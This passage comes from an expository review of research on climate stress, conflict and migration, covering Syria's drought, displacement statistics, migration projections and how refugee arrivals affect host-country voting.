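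### How drought and heat could lead to violence

A statistical effect is more convincing if someone can explain how it comes about. The experts in the 2019 assessment had low confidence in all the proposed mechanisms, but the evidence for some is better than for others.

The best-supported explanation for how climate stress leads to conflict is lost farm income. A farmer whose crop has died gives up much less by joining an armed group than one with a good crop. If this is how drought leads to violence, anything that protects income from the weather should weaken the effect. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe several studies in which it did. In Indonesia, poor rainfall was much less closely linked to violence where farmers had irrigation. In China between 1470 and 1900, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts once farmers had adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato. Elsewhere, cash payments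 and guaranteed jobs have weakened the effect of weather on violence. Drought can also weaken a government's ability to keep order. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) explains that failed crops and slow growth reduce what the state can do.

But a poor harvest can also reduce violence. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) examines croplands where local weather follows El Niño. In areas of average exposure, a moderate El Niño reduced violence against civilians by just over 3% in the early months after harvest, and fighting between armed groups by just under 3%. The proposed explanation is that raiding farmers is less rewarding when stores are low, and that an army cannot campaign without food. This doesn't contradict the study of outbreaks, which measures something different, because a bad season could help to start a war in one place while postponing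 raids in a war elsewhere.

Competition over land and water is a more direct mechanism, and the clearest examples come from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Herders there move their animals with the seasons. When the rains fail on their usual pastures, they have to graze the animals on farmland, and Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn found that the resulting encounters with farmers make violence more likely. Movement therefore plays a direct part in this violence, but von Uexkull and Buhaug find little evidence that it raises the risk of conflict elsewhere.

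Even here, politics matters a great deal. McGuirk and Nunn found a weaker effect where herders had better representation in the national government. Andrea Guariso and Thorsten Rogall found that ethnic conflict in Africa was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than its better-connected neighbours. Mach and colleagues note that communities sometimes respond to shortage by cooperating, agreeing on how to share what is left.

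Heat may also make people more aggressive. Ingvild Almås and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature of laboratory rooms in Nairobi and in Berkeley, California, while volunteers played economic games. One game, "Joy of Destruction", imitates aggression by letting players harm each other. In the hotter room in Nairobi, participants from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups behaved more destructively. Unlike the studies of droughts and wars, this was an experiment, so there is little doubt about cause and effect. But heat-induced aggression would explain a street fight much better than a civil war, which requires organisation, money and weapons.

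### Syria

No case has attracted more attention than Syria. In 2015 the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that the drought of 2006–09 had contributed to the civil war that began in 2011. In their account, human-caused climate change contributed to the drought, the drought drove large numbers of farming families into the cities, and the families' arrival increased the social and economic pressures that led to war. Other scholars have cited the 2015 article more than 1,600 times, according to *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, an annotated bibliography from Lund University in Sweden.

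Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, examined these claims and found "no solid evidence" that migration from the drought had helped to start the war. They also concluded that Syria does not support the idea of climate change as a threat multiplier. Kelley's team and other scholars replied. In one reply, Hendrix (2017) found Kelley's case for the influence of climate change on the drought convincing, but thought Kelley's article had done very little to show that the drought caused the war. This assessment is fair, because rainfall data cannot show why people protested.

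The best evidence for the later steps comes from *Climatic stress, internal migration, and Syrian civil war onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2020), which used satellite images of lights at night to estimate where people lived. Lights dimmed where the drought was severe, which suggests that people left. Protest was more likely in regions that the drought had hit less hard, and in Sunni Arab areas it was more likely where lights had grown brighter between 2005 and 2010. One would expect this pattern if migrants had added to local grievances. However, lights also grow brighter when a town becomes richer or gets a better electricity supply. In addition, the study concerns protest, which turned into war only later.

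Satellite images also provide evidence against the migration argument. *The Drought–Migration–Conflict Nexus* (von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund, 2025), a brief for the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), reports that by 2010 farmers were again using about 90% of Syria's cultivable land, close to a record. Migration before the war was mostly temporary and within the country, and families used it to earn money in bad years. People began to flee abroad in large numbers after the fighting started. The institute announced that this had "debunked" the popular account. That claim goes a little too far, because the recovery of farming by 2010 does not show that families who left their land in 2008 had returned or paid their debts.

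The drought also doesn't explain why some parts of Syria suffered so much more than others. Selby's follow-up article, *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II*, examines Hasakah, a north-eastern province where the crisis was exceptionally severe. He attributes this severity to the collapse of a national system of farming and state support, and to Hasakah's position as a borderland contested by rival ethnic groups. In his view, politics and conflict caused the scarcity, the reverse of the usual account.

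Researchers have seldom asked Syrian farmers about drought, migration and conflict. Most studies have relied on weather data and estimates of how many people moved, as Pinar Dinc and Lina Eklund point out in CMES's *Syrian Farmers, Drought, Migration and Conflict*. They surveyed 82 former farmers in Turkey and interviewed 16 people at length. This is a start, though a sample of refugees leaves out everyone who stayed in Syria.

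Syria's drought clearly ruined many farmers, and some of them may have joined the protests or added to the pressures behind them. But one country's history cannot show whether there would have been a war without the drought. Von Uexkull and Buhaug, who blame the state's response for the war, add that Syria's neighbours were similarly exposed to extreme weather.

### Studying places already at war

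In 2018 Adams and colleagues objected that researchers tend to study places already at war, and the attention given to Syria is an example. If scholars investigate only the droughts that came before wars, every drought will look dangerous, because the sample leaves out those that passed peacefully. Mach and colleagues similarly say that their own field has concentrated on places where climate led to conflict and neglected peaceful and cooperative outcomes.

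Researchers who study mostly violent places can partly correct for that choice by comparing each place with itself over time, because the comparison includes its peaceful years. Following a violent district for thirty years can still show whether violence was worse in the dry years. But the result applies only to similar districts, and using it for a country with no recent history of war could exaggerate the danger there.

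A better approach is to study the whole world, including peaceful places. Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, did this for 1991 to 2015. He divided eight world regions into grid squares and counted a drought wherever conditions were at least one standard deviation drier than normal for the place and season. He tested whether 66 social, political and economic factors changed the effect of drought on the number of conflict deaths. To check that the results did not depend on one choice of method, he repeated the analysis about 900 times with different regions, types of conflict, time periods and grid square sizes.

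The only factor that mattered consistently was how likely conflict already was without a drought, and it made only a small difference. For each additional percentage point of existing risk, the effect of drought on deaths typically rose by 0.25 percentage points. By that estimate, if one district's existing risk was 40 points higher than another's, a drought would increase its death toll by only about 10 percentage points more. This pattern was statistically significant in just 17.7% of the analyses, when chance alone could produce significant results in up to 10%, and at least a quarter of the estimates pointed in the opposite direction.

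This is probably the most direct test so far of the idea that climate stress is a "threat multiplier". Drought does seem to do more harm where the threat of conflict is already high, as the term implies, but the multiplier is modest. The result also supports part of the objection about sampling. If drought has a larger effect in dangerous places, estimates from those places will be too high for peaceful ones.

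Gaps in the data may bias results in the other direction. Michelini notes that the Uppsala programme's records omit clashes in which nobody dies and tend to miss events in rural areas. Fights between herders and farmers happen in those areas, so the violence most closely connected with drought may also be the least well recorded.

### The Joint Research Centre's judgements in 2026

Von Uexkull and Buhaug graded the main conclusions of this research for the European Commission. They used the confidence scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. High confidence generally means strong evidence and broad agreement, and low confidence means limited evidence, disagreement among experts, or both.

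| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Whether and how climate affects conflict depends critically on the society it strikes | High |
| Poverty, bad government, past violence and similar conditions have affected conflict more than variations in climate have | High |
| War often devastates people's ability to cope with climate change | High |
| Climate affects the course of existing conflicts more consistently than the outbreak of new ones | Medium |
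| Climate matters more for local violence, such as fights between communities, than for major wars | Medium |
| Lost income, acute shortages and food insecurity are plausible pathways to conflict | Medium |
| More warming will bring a higher risk of conflict in the long term | Medium |
| Climate change may increase the risk of war between states, for example over shared rivers | Low |

The evidence that war reduces people's ability to cope with climate stress is rated stronger than the evidence for any pathway from climate to war. A district where fighting has killed livestock, destroyed roads and broken trust between neighbours will suffer more from the next drought, whatever started the fighting. In fragile countries, conflict and the harm from drought can therefore reinforce each other, even if drought has only a small effect on violence.

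The judgement about outbreaks may need revision because the brief does not cite the El Niño study, which measured new conflicts and found an effect. One study with a modest sample is unlikely to overturn that judgement, but it weakens the argument that drought only worsens wars already in progress.

Von Uexkull and Buhaug also warn, with low confidence, that findings from the past may become less useful as the world warms, because societies may soon face conditions that none of these studies could cover.

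## How climate stress moves people and keeps others in place

In 2025, disasters forced people to move within their own countries 29.9 million times, and conflict and violence forced them to move 32.3 million times, according to the *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC). This was the first year in which IDMC recorded more movements from conflict than from disasters, but one year is not enough to establish a trend. Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for about three-fifths of the conflict movements. Disaster movements fell by 35% from an exceptional 2024 but were still 13% above the average for the decade.

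### What the totals include

Earthquakes, tsunamis and other geophysical hazards, which have nothing to do with the weather, caused about 2.5 million of the movements. Nearly 1.6 million of those were evacuations in Chile and Japan after tsunami alerts, and no large-scale destruction followed. Storms caused 17.9 million movements, floods a little under 7.9 million and wildfires about 694,000. That leaves about 0.9 million for all other hazards, including drought. The true figure for drought is probably higher, because a family that leaves in its third dry year can easily be mistaken for one that is moving to find work.

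The totals also cannot show how many people would have fled without global warming. The Philippines had 10.7 million disaster movements in 2025, more than a third of the world total, but it had typhoons long before the climate warmed. A high count can reflect effective protection, because IDMC counts evacuations as displacements even when a country moves people out of a cyclone's path and brings them home two days later.

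Conflict and disasters caused similar numbers of movements, but conflict left five times as many people still away from home. At the end of 2025, 68.6 million people were displaced inside their own countries because of conflict, and 13.6 million because of disasters. This is probably because most people who flee a storm can soon return, while a war may keep them away for years. The ratio is approximate, since nearly three-quarters of the countries with people displaced by conflict had no up-to-date figures.

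Even specialists can confuse the number of people displaced with the number of movements. Petrova, Zantout and colleagues (2026), in *Compound and heterogeneous relationships between climate extremes and global net migration*, write that disasters displaced roughly 265 million people over the past decade. That is almost exactly ten times IDMC's annual average number of movements.

### El Niño in East Africa

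Nearly 90 million displaced people live in countries exposed to climate hazards, according to a report published on 6 November 2026 by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. The report also covers people whom the weather has uprooted again. In Syria, for example, where nearly four million people have recently returned, floods along the Euphrates displaced thousands in May, according to Global Issues' *‘No Escape’ for refugees on the frontlines of the climate crisis* (2026). More than two-thirds of the refugees who went home in the first half of 2026 returned to countries that are highly vulnerable to climate hazards.

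The report also forecasts displacement in Somalia, Kenya, South Sudan and Uganda. Global Issues, which carried the UN's own news story, wrote that El Niño flooding "is expected to" force three million people there to flee by the end of the year, while The Straits Times wrote "up to 3 million". In August, the Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, gave the same number for the same four countries as the worst of three scenarios. DevelopmentAid's *El Niño could displace up to three million people in East Africa* (2026) reported that the mildest scenario was 750,000. UNHCR probably took its figure from the Danish Refugee Council. If so, "expected" presents a worst case as a prediction.

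The Danish Refugee Council's model combines rainfall forecasts with data on flood exposure, seasons, rivers and past displacement. Its worst case is conceivable, since floods displaced more than two million people in the region in 2023. But the season started slowly in Somalia, which accounts for 60% of the worst-case total, or 1.8 million people. Floods displaced just over 17,500 people there in October, according to Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026). The rains last until December, and in mid-November UN officials still thought hundreds of thousands more people might have to flee.

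Drought had already done far more damage. Between January and September, more than 800,000 people in Somalia left their homes, and UNHCR attributed 70% of this displacement to drought. Assigning each case a single cause is a simplification, because fighting had escalated since March and the number of people receiving food aid had fallen from 1.1 million in January to about 600,000 in June, mainly for lack of money. Some of the families counted as displaced by drought might have stayed if they had kept receiving food.

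El Niño can bring both kinds of shock to one region. According to FSNWG (2026), a working group on food security, it tends to reduce the main June-to-September rains in western parts of East Africa, including Sudan and much of Ethiopia, and to cause floods from October to December further east, in Somalia and Kenya. The Danish Refugee Council expected these floods to affect up to 10 million people, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Est* (2026). Even if three million of them were displaced, most would stay where they are.

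### A reason to leave and less money to go

Climate shocks can make people want to migrate but less able to afford it. A flood that destroys a house gives the owners a reason to leave, but it may also destroy the savings, livestock or land they would have used to pay for the journey. In the invented millet family, the drought that made the couple want to go also lowered the price of the goats they sold to pay for the trip. A slightly poorer family would have had the same reason to leave but no money for the bus, while a richer one might have drilled a well and stayed.

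Because of these opposite effects, a low rate of departure does not mean that people are coping. To separate those who stay by choice from those who are stuck, researchers have to ask people whether they want to leave and find out whether they could. Freihardt (2025), in *Trapped by climate change?*, did this along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where the monsoon brings floods and the river erodes its banks, in some places by several hundred metres a year.

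Freihardt's team interviewed 1,515 heads of household at 36 places along 250 kilometres of river, before the 2021 monsoon and again a few months after it. He sorted those who had stayed through flooding or erosion into three groups:

- Involuntary: people who wanted to leave but could not. They made up 13%.
- Voluntary: people who could have left but preferred to stay. They made up 82%.
- Acquiescent: people who preferred to stay and could not have left anyway. They made up 5%.

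The grandmother in the millet family, who had no bus fare and said she was never going, would belong to the last group.

The people who stayed most often cited attachment to the place, a shortage of land elsewhere and a lack of resources. These results suggest that not everyone living on a dangerous riverbank is trapped. But erosion also made households poorer and made those who stayed more likely to be there against their will, as one would expect if shocks make people more eager to leave but less able to.

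The 13% could be too low as a general estimate. The survey covered a single monsoon, and 88% of the respondents were men, whose wives and children might have answered differently. Freihardt also acknowledges that a low ability to move can itself weaken the wish to move. Someone with no education and no prospect of work in the city may stop wanting to go there, and the survey would then count that person as preferring to stay, even though an obstacle led to the preference. Border policy can also stop people who could afford the journey.

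### Floods, droughts and cyclones

Findings from one riverbank may not apply elsewhere. Petrova and colleagues examined districts in 216 countries and territories from 2000 to 2019. They compared each district's net migration (arrivals minus departures) with the share of its population affected by floods, droughts or tropical cyclones. They separated districts that usually lose people from those that usually attract them, and poorer countries from richer ones. They tracked net migration for five years after each event.

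| Hazard | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Districts that usually lose people: lower net migration for two years. Districts that usually attract them: lower at once, and again after four to five years | Losing districts: lower after three years. Attracting districts: lower at once and in several later years |
| Drought | Losing districts: no clear change. Attracting districts: lower at once | Losing districts: lower after two years. Attracting districts: an early rise |
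| Tropical cyclone | Losing districts: higher after two years. Attracting districts: lower in all five years | Losing districts: no clear change. Attracting districts: lower after two years |

The drought results are the most relevant to the cascade, which usually starts with a failed harvest. In richer countries, drought seems to strengthen existing trends, with more people leaving districts that were already shrinking and more arriving in districts that were already growing. In poorer countries, the shrinking districts show no clear change. When drought there lasted two to four years in a row, fewer people left on balance. Repeated bad years may have used up the money people needed to move, although families may instead have learned to cope. Crop failure, measured separately, had no significant association with net migration in any group.

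This does not contradict the count of people displaced by drought in Somalia, because the study averages over many countries, most of them without Somalia's war, and misses anyone who moves to a camp in the same district. It also cannot distinguish internal from international migration, or a rise in departures from a fall in arrivals. For example, a flooded town may lose population mainly because fewer people move there.

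The timing is less certain than it looks in the table. Most countries count their populations only every several years, so Petrova and colleagues relied on estimates that fill the gaps between censuses. They advise caution about changes in the first year, including a puzzling rise in net migration in the year of a flood. They also judged the results in the table by 80% uncertainty ranges, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Three hazards, four groups of districts and five years give 60 estimates, so roughly a dozen could appear to show an effect by chance. The broad patterns, such as the repeated declines after floods, deserve more confidence than any single estimate. The researchers describe all the results as associations and do not claim cause and effect.

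### How researchers project migration

A projection of climate migration is an estimate of how many more people would move with climate change than without it. Researchers first use past data to estimate how migration responds to the weather, or to incomes that depend on the weather. They then choose a scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and another for population and the economy, calculate how many people would move with and without climate change, and subtract the second figure from the first. The result can be negative if warming makes more people too poor to leave than it drives out.

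*The magnitude of climate change-induced migration* (Schewe and Beyer, 2025) compared seven models of climate-driven migration for Africa around 2050. Among the models that try to describe migration as a whole, the lowest estimate was about 20,000 to 400,000 extra international moves and the highest was 3 to 9 million. For moves within countries, the results ranged from about 7 million fewer to 110 million more. Simpler statistical models widened the international range. One global study would imply 15 to 30 million extra moves from or between African countries.

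The estimates differ partly because the teams included different things. The lowest international estimate covers only how higher temperatures affect migration by slowing economic growth and changing incomes. One projection of internal migration covers only drought, while another adds floods and several slower hazards. But the models differ in so many other ways that Schewe and Beyer could not trace the disagreement to any particular choice.

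Researchers usually choose between models by checking them against the past. The reviewers found such a check for only two of the seven models, and neither model reproduced the actual rises and falls in migration, so there is little reason to trust any one of the seven over another.

### Why a good fit can give a bad forecast

The simpler models show most clearly what goes wrong. In principle, the number of migrants m depends on the climate, C, and on everything else, X, which includes income, roads, laws and relatives abroad:

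m = f(C, X)

Researchers can measure only part of X, so they simplify. They assume that climate and everything else act separately, which lets them split the function into two parts and multiply them. They then treat the part that contains X as a constant, b, and usually give the climate part a simple form:

m = g(C) × h(X) = b × C^α

The exponent α measures how strongly migration responds to climate. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line, log m = log b + α log C, so standard statistical methods can estimate its slope, α.

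Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is a measure of dryness equal to 1 in a normal year, b is 1,000 and α is 0.5. In a normal year, 1,000 people leave the district. In a year that is four times as dry, C^α is the square root of 4, or 2, so 2,000 people leave. Under this equation, departures double whether or not families have savings. In reality, how people respond to drought depends on what they can afford, and the first assumption removes that interaction.

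The second assumption becomes a bigger problem the further ahead one looks. In economists' scenarios, the world economy grows to between three and eight times its present size by 2100. Roads, wages and family sizes will change too, but b stays at 1,000. A fixed b also leaves out the ways migration affects later migration. People who have left cannot leave again, which reduces later departures, while those who have settled in a city can offer a cousin a bed and news of a job, which increases them.

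A model like this can still fit past data very well. Researchers often give each country its own b, which is larger for countries that have always sent more migrants abroad. The model then matches the differences between countries almost automatically, but this doesn't explain why the number of migrants from any one country rises or falls. Schewe and Beyer report that models of this family generally explain differences between places but not changes over time, which a projection for 2050 has to predict.

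The same equation works much better for testing whether weather affects migration at all, which α can show over a short period in which X hardly changes. Many studies have found that it does. Schewe and Beyer therefore suggest asking how many people have already moved because of climate change. Only two of the models they reviewed have been used to estimate this, and they gave opposite results. In one, climate change reduced international migration from Africa by tens of thousands of moves over 30 years, because slower economic growth left people too poor to leave. In the other, it added about 5 million international moves and about 170 million moves from countryside to city over 40 years. The first model covers only the effect through economic growth, so both could be partly right, but the size of the overall effect remains very uncertain.

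### The 200 million

Journalists and academics regularly cite estimates that climate change will force between 200 million and 1 billion people to move. UNHCR (2026) considers the evidence for such severe scenarios sparse and expects more varied changes in how people move. Its caution is more persuasive because larger numbers could help it raise money for displaced people.

People who cite the lower figure today are often referring to *Groundswell*, a pair of World Bank reports from 2018 and 2021. The second projected that up to 216 million people in six regions could move within their own countries by 2050. This was the high end of its most pessimistic scenario, which assumed high emissions and unequal development. In its most favourable scenario, the number could be as low as 44 million. The projections covered slow pressures, namely water shortage, falling crop yields, and rising seas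 with the storm surges they worsen. They left out most sudden disasters and all migration across borders.

The 216 million people in *Groundswell* would be internal migrants, and many of them might go no further than the nearest city. The report therefore doesn't support the claim that 200 million climate refugees will arrive at the borders of rich countries. The World Bank also didn't present the number as a forecast. For Bangladesh, the 2018 report gave a figure of up to 13.3 million internal migrants by 2050, and Freihardt correctly keeps the "up to" when he cites it. Schewe, who helped write the 2021 report, is one of the two reviewers who now advise limited confidence in such projections.

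The figure of 200 million is older than *Groundswell*. Norman Myers, a British environmentalist, warned of that many environmental refugees in the 1990s. He based the estimate largely on how many people lived in places at risk. That method treats everyone exposed to a hazard as a future migrant, and the Jamuna survey shows how wrong that assumption can be.

### The argument over "myths"

The best-known criticism of such numbers is *Climate migration myths*, a 2019 commentary in *Nature Climate Change* by the Dutch social scientist Ingrid Boas and many co-authors. They argued that claims about climate change causing mass migration are misleading and keep resurfacing in research and policy. People move for several reasons at once, often temporarily and over short distances, and many do not move at all. Boas and her co-authors wanted researchers to study this whole range of behaviour and stop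 looking for a coming mass migration.

Most of the newer evidence supports the critics. Disasters displace millions of people but usually not for long, poor districts show no clear loss of population after a drought, and the projections of large-scale migration rest on models that cannot explain past migration. The criticism applies especially to the popular version of the cascade, which depends on large numbers of people travelling from failed farms to foreign borders.

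Schewe and Beyer found no support in the projections for critics' occasional assumption that future climate migration will stay mostly inside countries. Of three studies that estimated both internal and international migration, one projected more internal migration, one more international, and one about the same amount of each. Recent models may project more international migration because they include the effects of climate on whole economies, and a long economic decline may send people abroad who would have returned home after a flood. The question remains open, since these are the same unreliable models and cannot prove the critics wrong.

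The evidence that climate stress will make very large numbers of people migrate is weak, but that doesn't mean the number will be small. Like the studies of conflict, these estimates rely on data from a period of only moderate warming. If people can adapt up to some limit and then have to leave, for instance when a well runs dry permanently or salt ruins their last field, past data would give little warning of these departures. A sudden increase would then surprise people who expect little migration, just as people who expect mass migration would be surprised if many stayed where they are.

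## What arrivals do to politics in the places that receive them

Even if climate stress sends few people across borders, their arrival could destabilise a place if residents reacted strongly enough. Residents might turn to violence, or they might change their attitudes and votes. Violence needs separate evidence from changes in attitudes and votes, because voting for a party that wants less immigration is ordinary democratic politics, not instability, although it can lead to harder borders.

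Nearly all the evidence concerns refugees from war and persecution, since few official statistics identify people who moved because of a drought. Refugees are an imperfect substitute for climate migrants because they often arrive suddenly, live in camps and attract international aid, while a farmer who moves to the nearest city after a bad harvest may get no help.

### Refugees and armed conflict

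Many researchers have thought that refugees help wars spread. Salehyan and Gleditsch (2006) argued in *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* that refugee movements can carry weapons, fighters and ideas across a border, upset the balance between ethnic groups and increase competition for work. In their data, countries that hosted more refugees from their neighbours were more likely to have a civil war. But people usually flee to a neighbouring country, which may face the same regional troubles whether or not it takes them in.

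*Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict* (Zhou and Shaver, 2021) compared provinces instead of whole countries, using UN records of refugee camps and settlements in 999 provinces of 70 countries between 1990 and 2018. It found no evidence that hosting refugees started new conflicts, prolonged existing ones or made them deadlier. The yearly chance of a new conflict was about 7.2% without refugees and 1.4 percentage points lower with them, though the uncertainty range for that difference almost reached zero. When the paper extended the 2006 study to more recent decades, the earlier result no longer held.

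Zhou and Shaver tested whether refugees appear harmless only because they settle in safer provinces. They examined provinces that did not yet host refugees but later would. Once they had accounted for other differences, these provinces had about as much conflict as the rest, so refugees' choice of location probably doesn't explain the result.

The chance of a new conflict fell most, from about 8.9% to 3.9%, where a country's refugee sites were all in one province. Zhou and Shaver attribute this to the aid, roads and trade that a large, concentrated group of refugees attracts, and satellite images of lights at night support this explanation. People who move because of drought would usually attract less investment, so the places that receive them may not gain in the same way. The study found no clear effect on conflict from the presence of people displaced within their own country, but the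 estimate was too imprecise to tell us much.

Unrest is more common in less deadly forms, such as protests and riots. The Joint Data Center's *The effects of refugees' camps on hosting areas* finds that refugee camps lead to more protests for about two years after they open, but not to a significant increase in deadly organised violence at any time. Data on armed conflict would also leave out much of the anti-migrant rioting since 2024.

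One study of 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa did find more deadly violence. In *Do Refugee Encampment Policies Contribute to Communal Conflict?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2019), the political scientist Kerstin Fisk reports about 82% more clashes between ethnic or other identity groups in places with refugee camps, with a larger effect where the host population was politically marginalised. Fisk measured communal fighting, not civil war, so this result and Zhou and Shaver's could both be right. But the study compared different places, and refugee sites cluster in regions where fighting is already common, which could make the camps look more dangerous than they are.

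### Eastern Congo and Tanzania

In 1994, refugees from Rwanda fled to western Tanzania and to the east of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Armed groups among the refugees in Congo contributed to the wars that began there in 1996 and 1998. In western Tanzania, refugees from Rwanda and its neighbours increased the population by more than half, but no war followed.

Bertinelli, Cömertpay and Maystadt offer a partial explanation in *Ethnic diversity and conflict in sub-Saharan Africa*. They studied 5,194 locations in 23 countries from 2005 to 2016 and used refugees' countries of origin to predict how camps changed the local ethnic mix. Ethnic polarisation raised the risk of conflict, but the number of refugees did not. Polarisation is highest when there are two large, ethnically distant groups of equal size. A one-standard-deviation increase in polarisation raised the intensity of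 violence by about 9%. When refugees add a small new group to many others, no group gains much from fighting, but when they strengthen one side of an existing rivalry, as in eastern Congo, there may be more to fight over, including the aid that comes with them.

*Should they stay or should they go?* (Bosetti and Peri, 2021), the study that deals most directly with climate, found no evidence that climate-induced migration made conflict more likely in receiving countries. It also found that hot years raised the risk of conflict less in countries where more people had emigrated in the past, perhaps because emigration relieved local tensions. If so, keeping people from leaving could make conflict at home more likely. These findings fit the Joint Research Centre brief, which found limited evidence that climate-related movement raises the risk of conflict outside pastoral regions such as the Sahel.

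### Refugees and elections in Denmark

Immigration's effect on votes is harder to study because migrants choose where to live. If they move to cities that are already tolerant, immigration will seem to make people tolerant, and if they move to poor districts with cheap housing, it will seem to make people angry.

Researchers could avoid this problem in Denmark. From 1986 to 1998 the government distributed refugees across all 275 municipalities roughly in proportion to population. Municipalities could not choose how many refugees they received, when they came or who they were. *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm, 2019) compared changes in the refugee share between elections with changes in the vote.

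In all but the largest 5% of municipalities, a one-percentage-point increase in refugees' share of the population raised the vote for anti-immigration parties by 1.34 points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 points in municipal ones. In a typical municipality of about 9,700 people, that increase is 97 refugees. These effects are sizeable, since the parties averaged only 7.6% of the vote in parliamentary elections and 5.6% in municipal ones. The centre-right also gained, while the left lost. Part of the municipal effect may have arisen because anti-immigration parties were more likely to stand for election where the government had placed more refugees.

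The reaction was stronger in municipalities that already had more immigrants, more crime or more wealthy residents. But in the largest municipalities, refugees had no effect on the anti-immigration vote or even reduced it. Differences in crime, unemployment and earlier immigration could not explain this gap. Dustmann and colleagues suggest that the kind of contact residents had with immigrants matters. City residents were more likely to have immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people elsewhere more often had refugees living nearby without necessarily getting to know them.

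### Passing through and staying

The difference between contact and exposure also helps explain results from the European refugee crisis of 2015. In Austria, some municipalities housed refugees while others only saw them pass through. The economist Andreas Steinmayr studied how each experience affected the far-right vote. Because refugees might go to places that already welcomed them, he used the availability of housing to predict which municipalities would become hosts. According to the summary of his work in *Expected Asylum Seekers and Far-Right Voting* (Adema, 2025), transit raised the far-right vote, but hosting reduced it.

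More than 800,000 people crossed from Turkey to Greece in 2015, and most of those who arrived on the islands near Turkey soon travelled on. Elias Dinas and colleagues studied support for the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn, using distance from Turkey to isolate the effect of arrivals. They found that each additional refugee per hundred residents raised the party's vote share by 0.60 to 0.74 percentage points, depending on the method. Two other studies of the same party found smaller effects, of 0.05 to 0.15 points.

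People who meet the same refugees for months at school or work may come to like them, an opportunity that people lack when they see only a crowd on the road and an overwhelmed local government. This may explain some of the differences in how places react to arrivals, but not all of them. In the Netherlands, one study found that far-right support fell close to new asylum centres, while another found that it rose at nearby polling stations. Both found that support declined the longer people lived near a centre, and neither found an effect across whole municipalities. The measured effect therefore depends on the size of the area studied and how much time has passed since the arrivals.

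### The average effect

*Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg, combined 31 estimates from 20 European studies. For each extra percentage point of immigrants, the estimated change in support for anti-immigration parties ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 2.36 points. A conventional average was a rise of about 0.4 points.

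But the least precise studies tended to report the largest effects. This would happen if researchers and journals favoured striking results, because a small or noisy study has to find a large effect to be statistically significant. When Cools and colleagues corrected for this, the average effect fell almost to zero. Effects still varied widely between places, so the Danish result could be right.

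*The Impact of Refugee Shocks on Host Countries* (Salathé, Malancu and Ruedin, 2025) is a more recent synthesis of 123 studies of sudden refugee arrivals. About half of the effects were not statistically significant, though votes for the radical right tended to rise. Neither the host country's wealth nor its cultural distance from the refugees clearly explained why effects differed between studies. Salathé and colleagues did not assess each study for bias, so Cools and colleagues are the better guide to the size of the effect on votes.

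All these comparisons measure only whether a town with more arrivals votes differently from one with fewer. If people across the country react to the same television pictures, every town may move to the right together. Local studies would then find little effect even if immigration had transformed national politics.

The evidence remains unsettled, and two studies of Ukrainians in Poland disagree about their effect on far-right voting. Clifton-Sprigg, Homburg and Vujić (2025), in *Refugee Exposure and Political Backlash*, found that Ukrainian refugees increased support for the far right, especially in rural and low-wage counties. *Migration Shocks and Voting* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026) found that exposure to Ukrainians reduced far-right voting once the Konfederacja party had adopted anti-Ukrainian rhetoric, and that this effect was about ten times stronger in areas with more refugees than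 in areas with more labour migrants. The results may differ because Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues predicted where refugees would go from where earlier Ukrainian migrants had settled. If those earlier migrants had already changed how their neighbours voted, their effect would be hard to separate from that of the refugees.

Immigration Policy Lab's *Migration is Driving Support For the Radical Right* (2024) suggests that emigration from a region could increase support for the radical right more than immigration does. A farming district that loses its young people after repeated droughts could therefore move to the right even if no migrants arrive.

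### When hosts benefit

About three-quarters of refugees live in low- and middle-income countries, where researchers have studied elections much less. *The Political Impact of Refugees in Africa* (Demir, Mayda and Maystadt, 2025) covers 16 countries from 2000 to 2016. It focuses on support for the governing party because few African parties define themselves by their position on immigration.

Hosting refugees helped the governing party in countries with inclusive policies, such as letting refugees work and move freely, but did not seem to help it elsewhere. In the inclusive countries, a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio of refugees to residents raised the party's vote share by about 2.5 points. The data cover refugees in camps, so the findings may not apply to people who settle in cities, as many climate migrants do.

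Whether residents become hostile to arrivals depends partly on whether they gain anything, and Uganda is the clearest example. Before its reforms in 2010, the president did worse in elections in areas with many refugees. The government then expanded refugees' rights and required that some of the aid go to the communities around them. Afterwards, according to *Liberalizing Refugee Hosting Policies without Losing the Vote*, a one-standard-deviation increase in refugee presence was associated with a gain of four percentage points for the government. New infrastructure and the opposition's reluctance to campaign against popular policies help explain the change.

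### Do people distinguish climate migrants?

In survey experiments, researchers describe migrants who differ in some respect, such as their reason for moving, and ask people whom they would accept. *This Warming Planet Should Learn How to Talk About Migration* (Martin Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the Migration Policy Institute, in which some studies found more support for climate migrants than for economic migrants and others found about the same support for both. Refugees usually received the most support, though the pattern seemed to reverse in Vietnam and Kenya.

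These experiments are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on who counts as a climate migrant. Many researchers also don't say whether the migrants come from abroad or from elsewhere in the same country, which could easily change people's answers. In practice, residents may not know why a newcomer left home. The father and son in the invented millet family would probably look like job-seekers to people in the border town.

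### Warnings of mass climate migration

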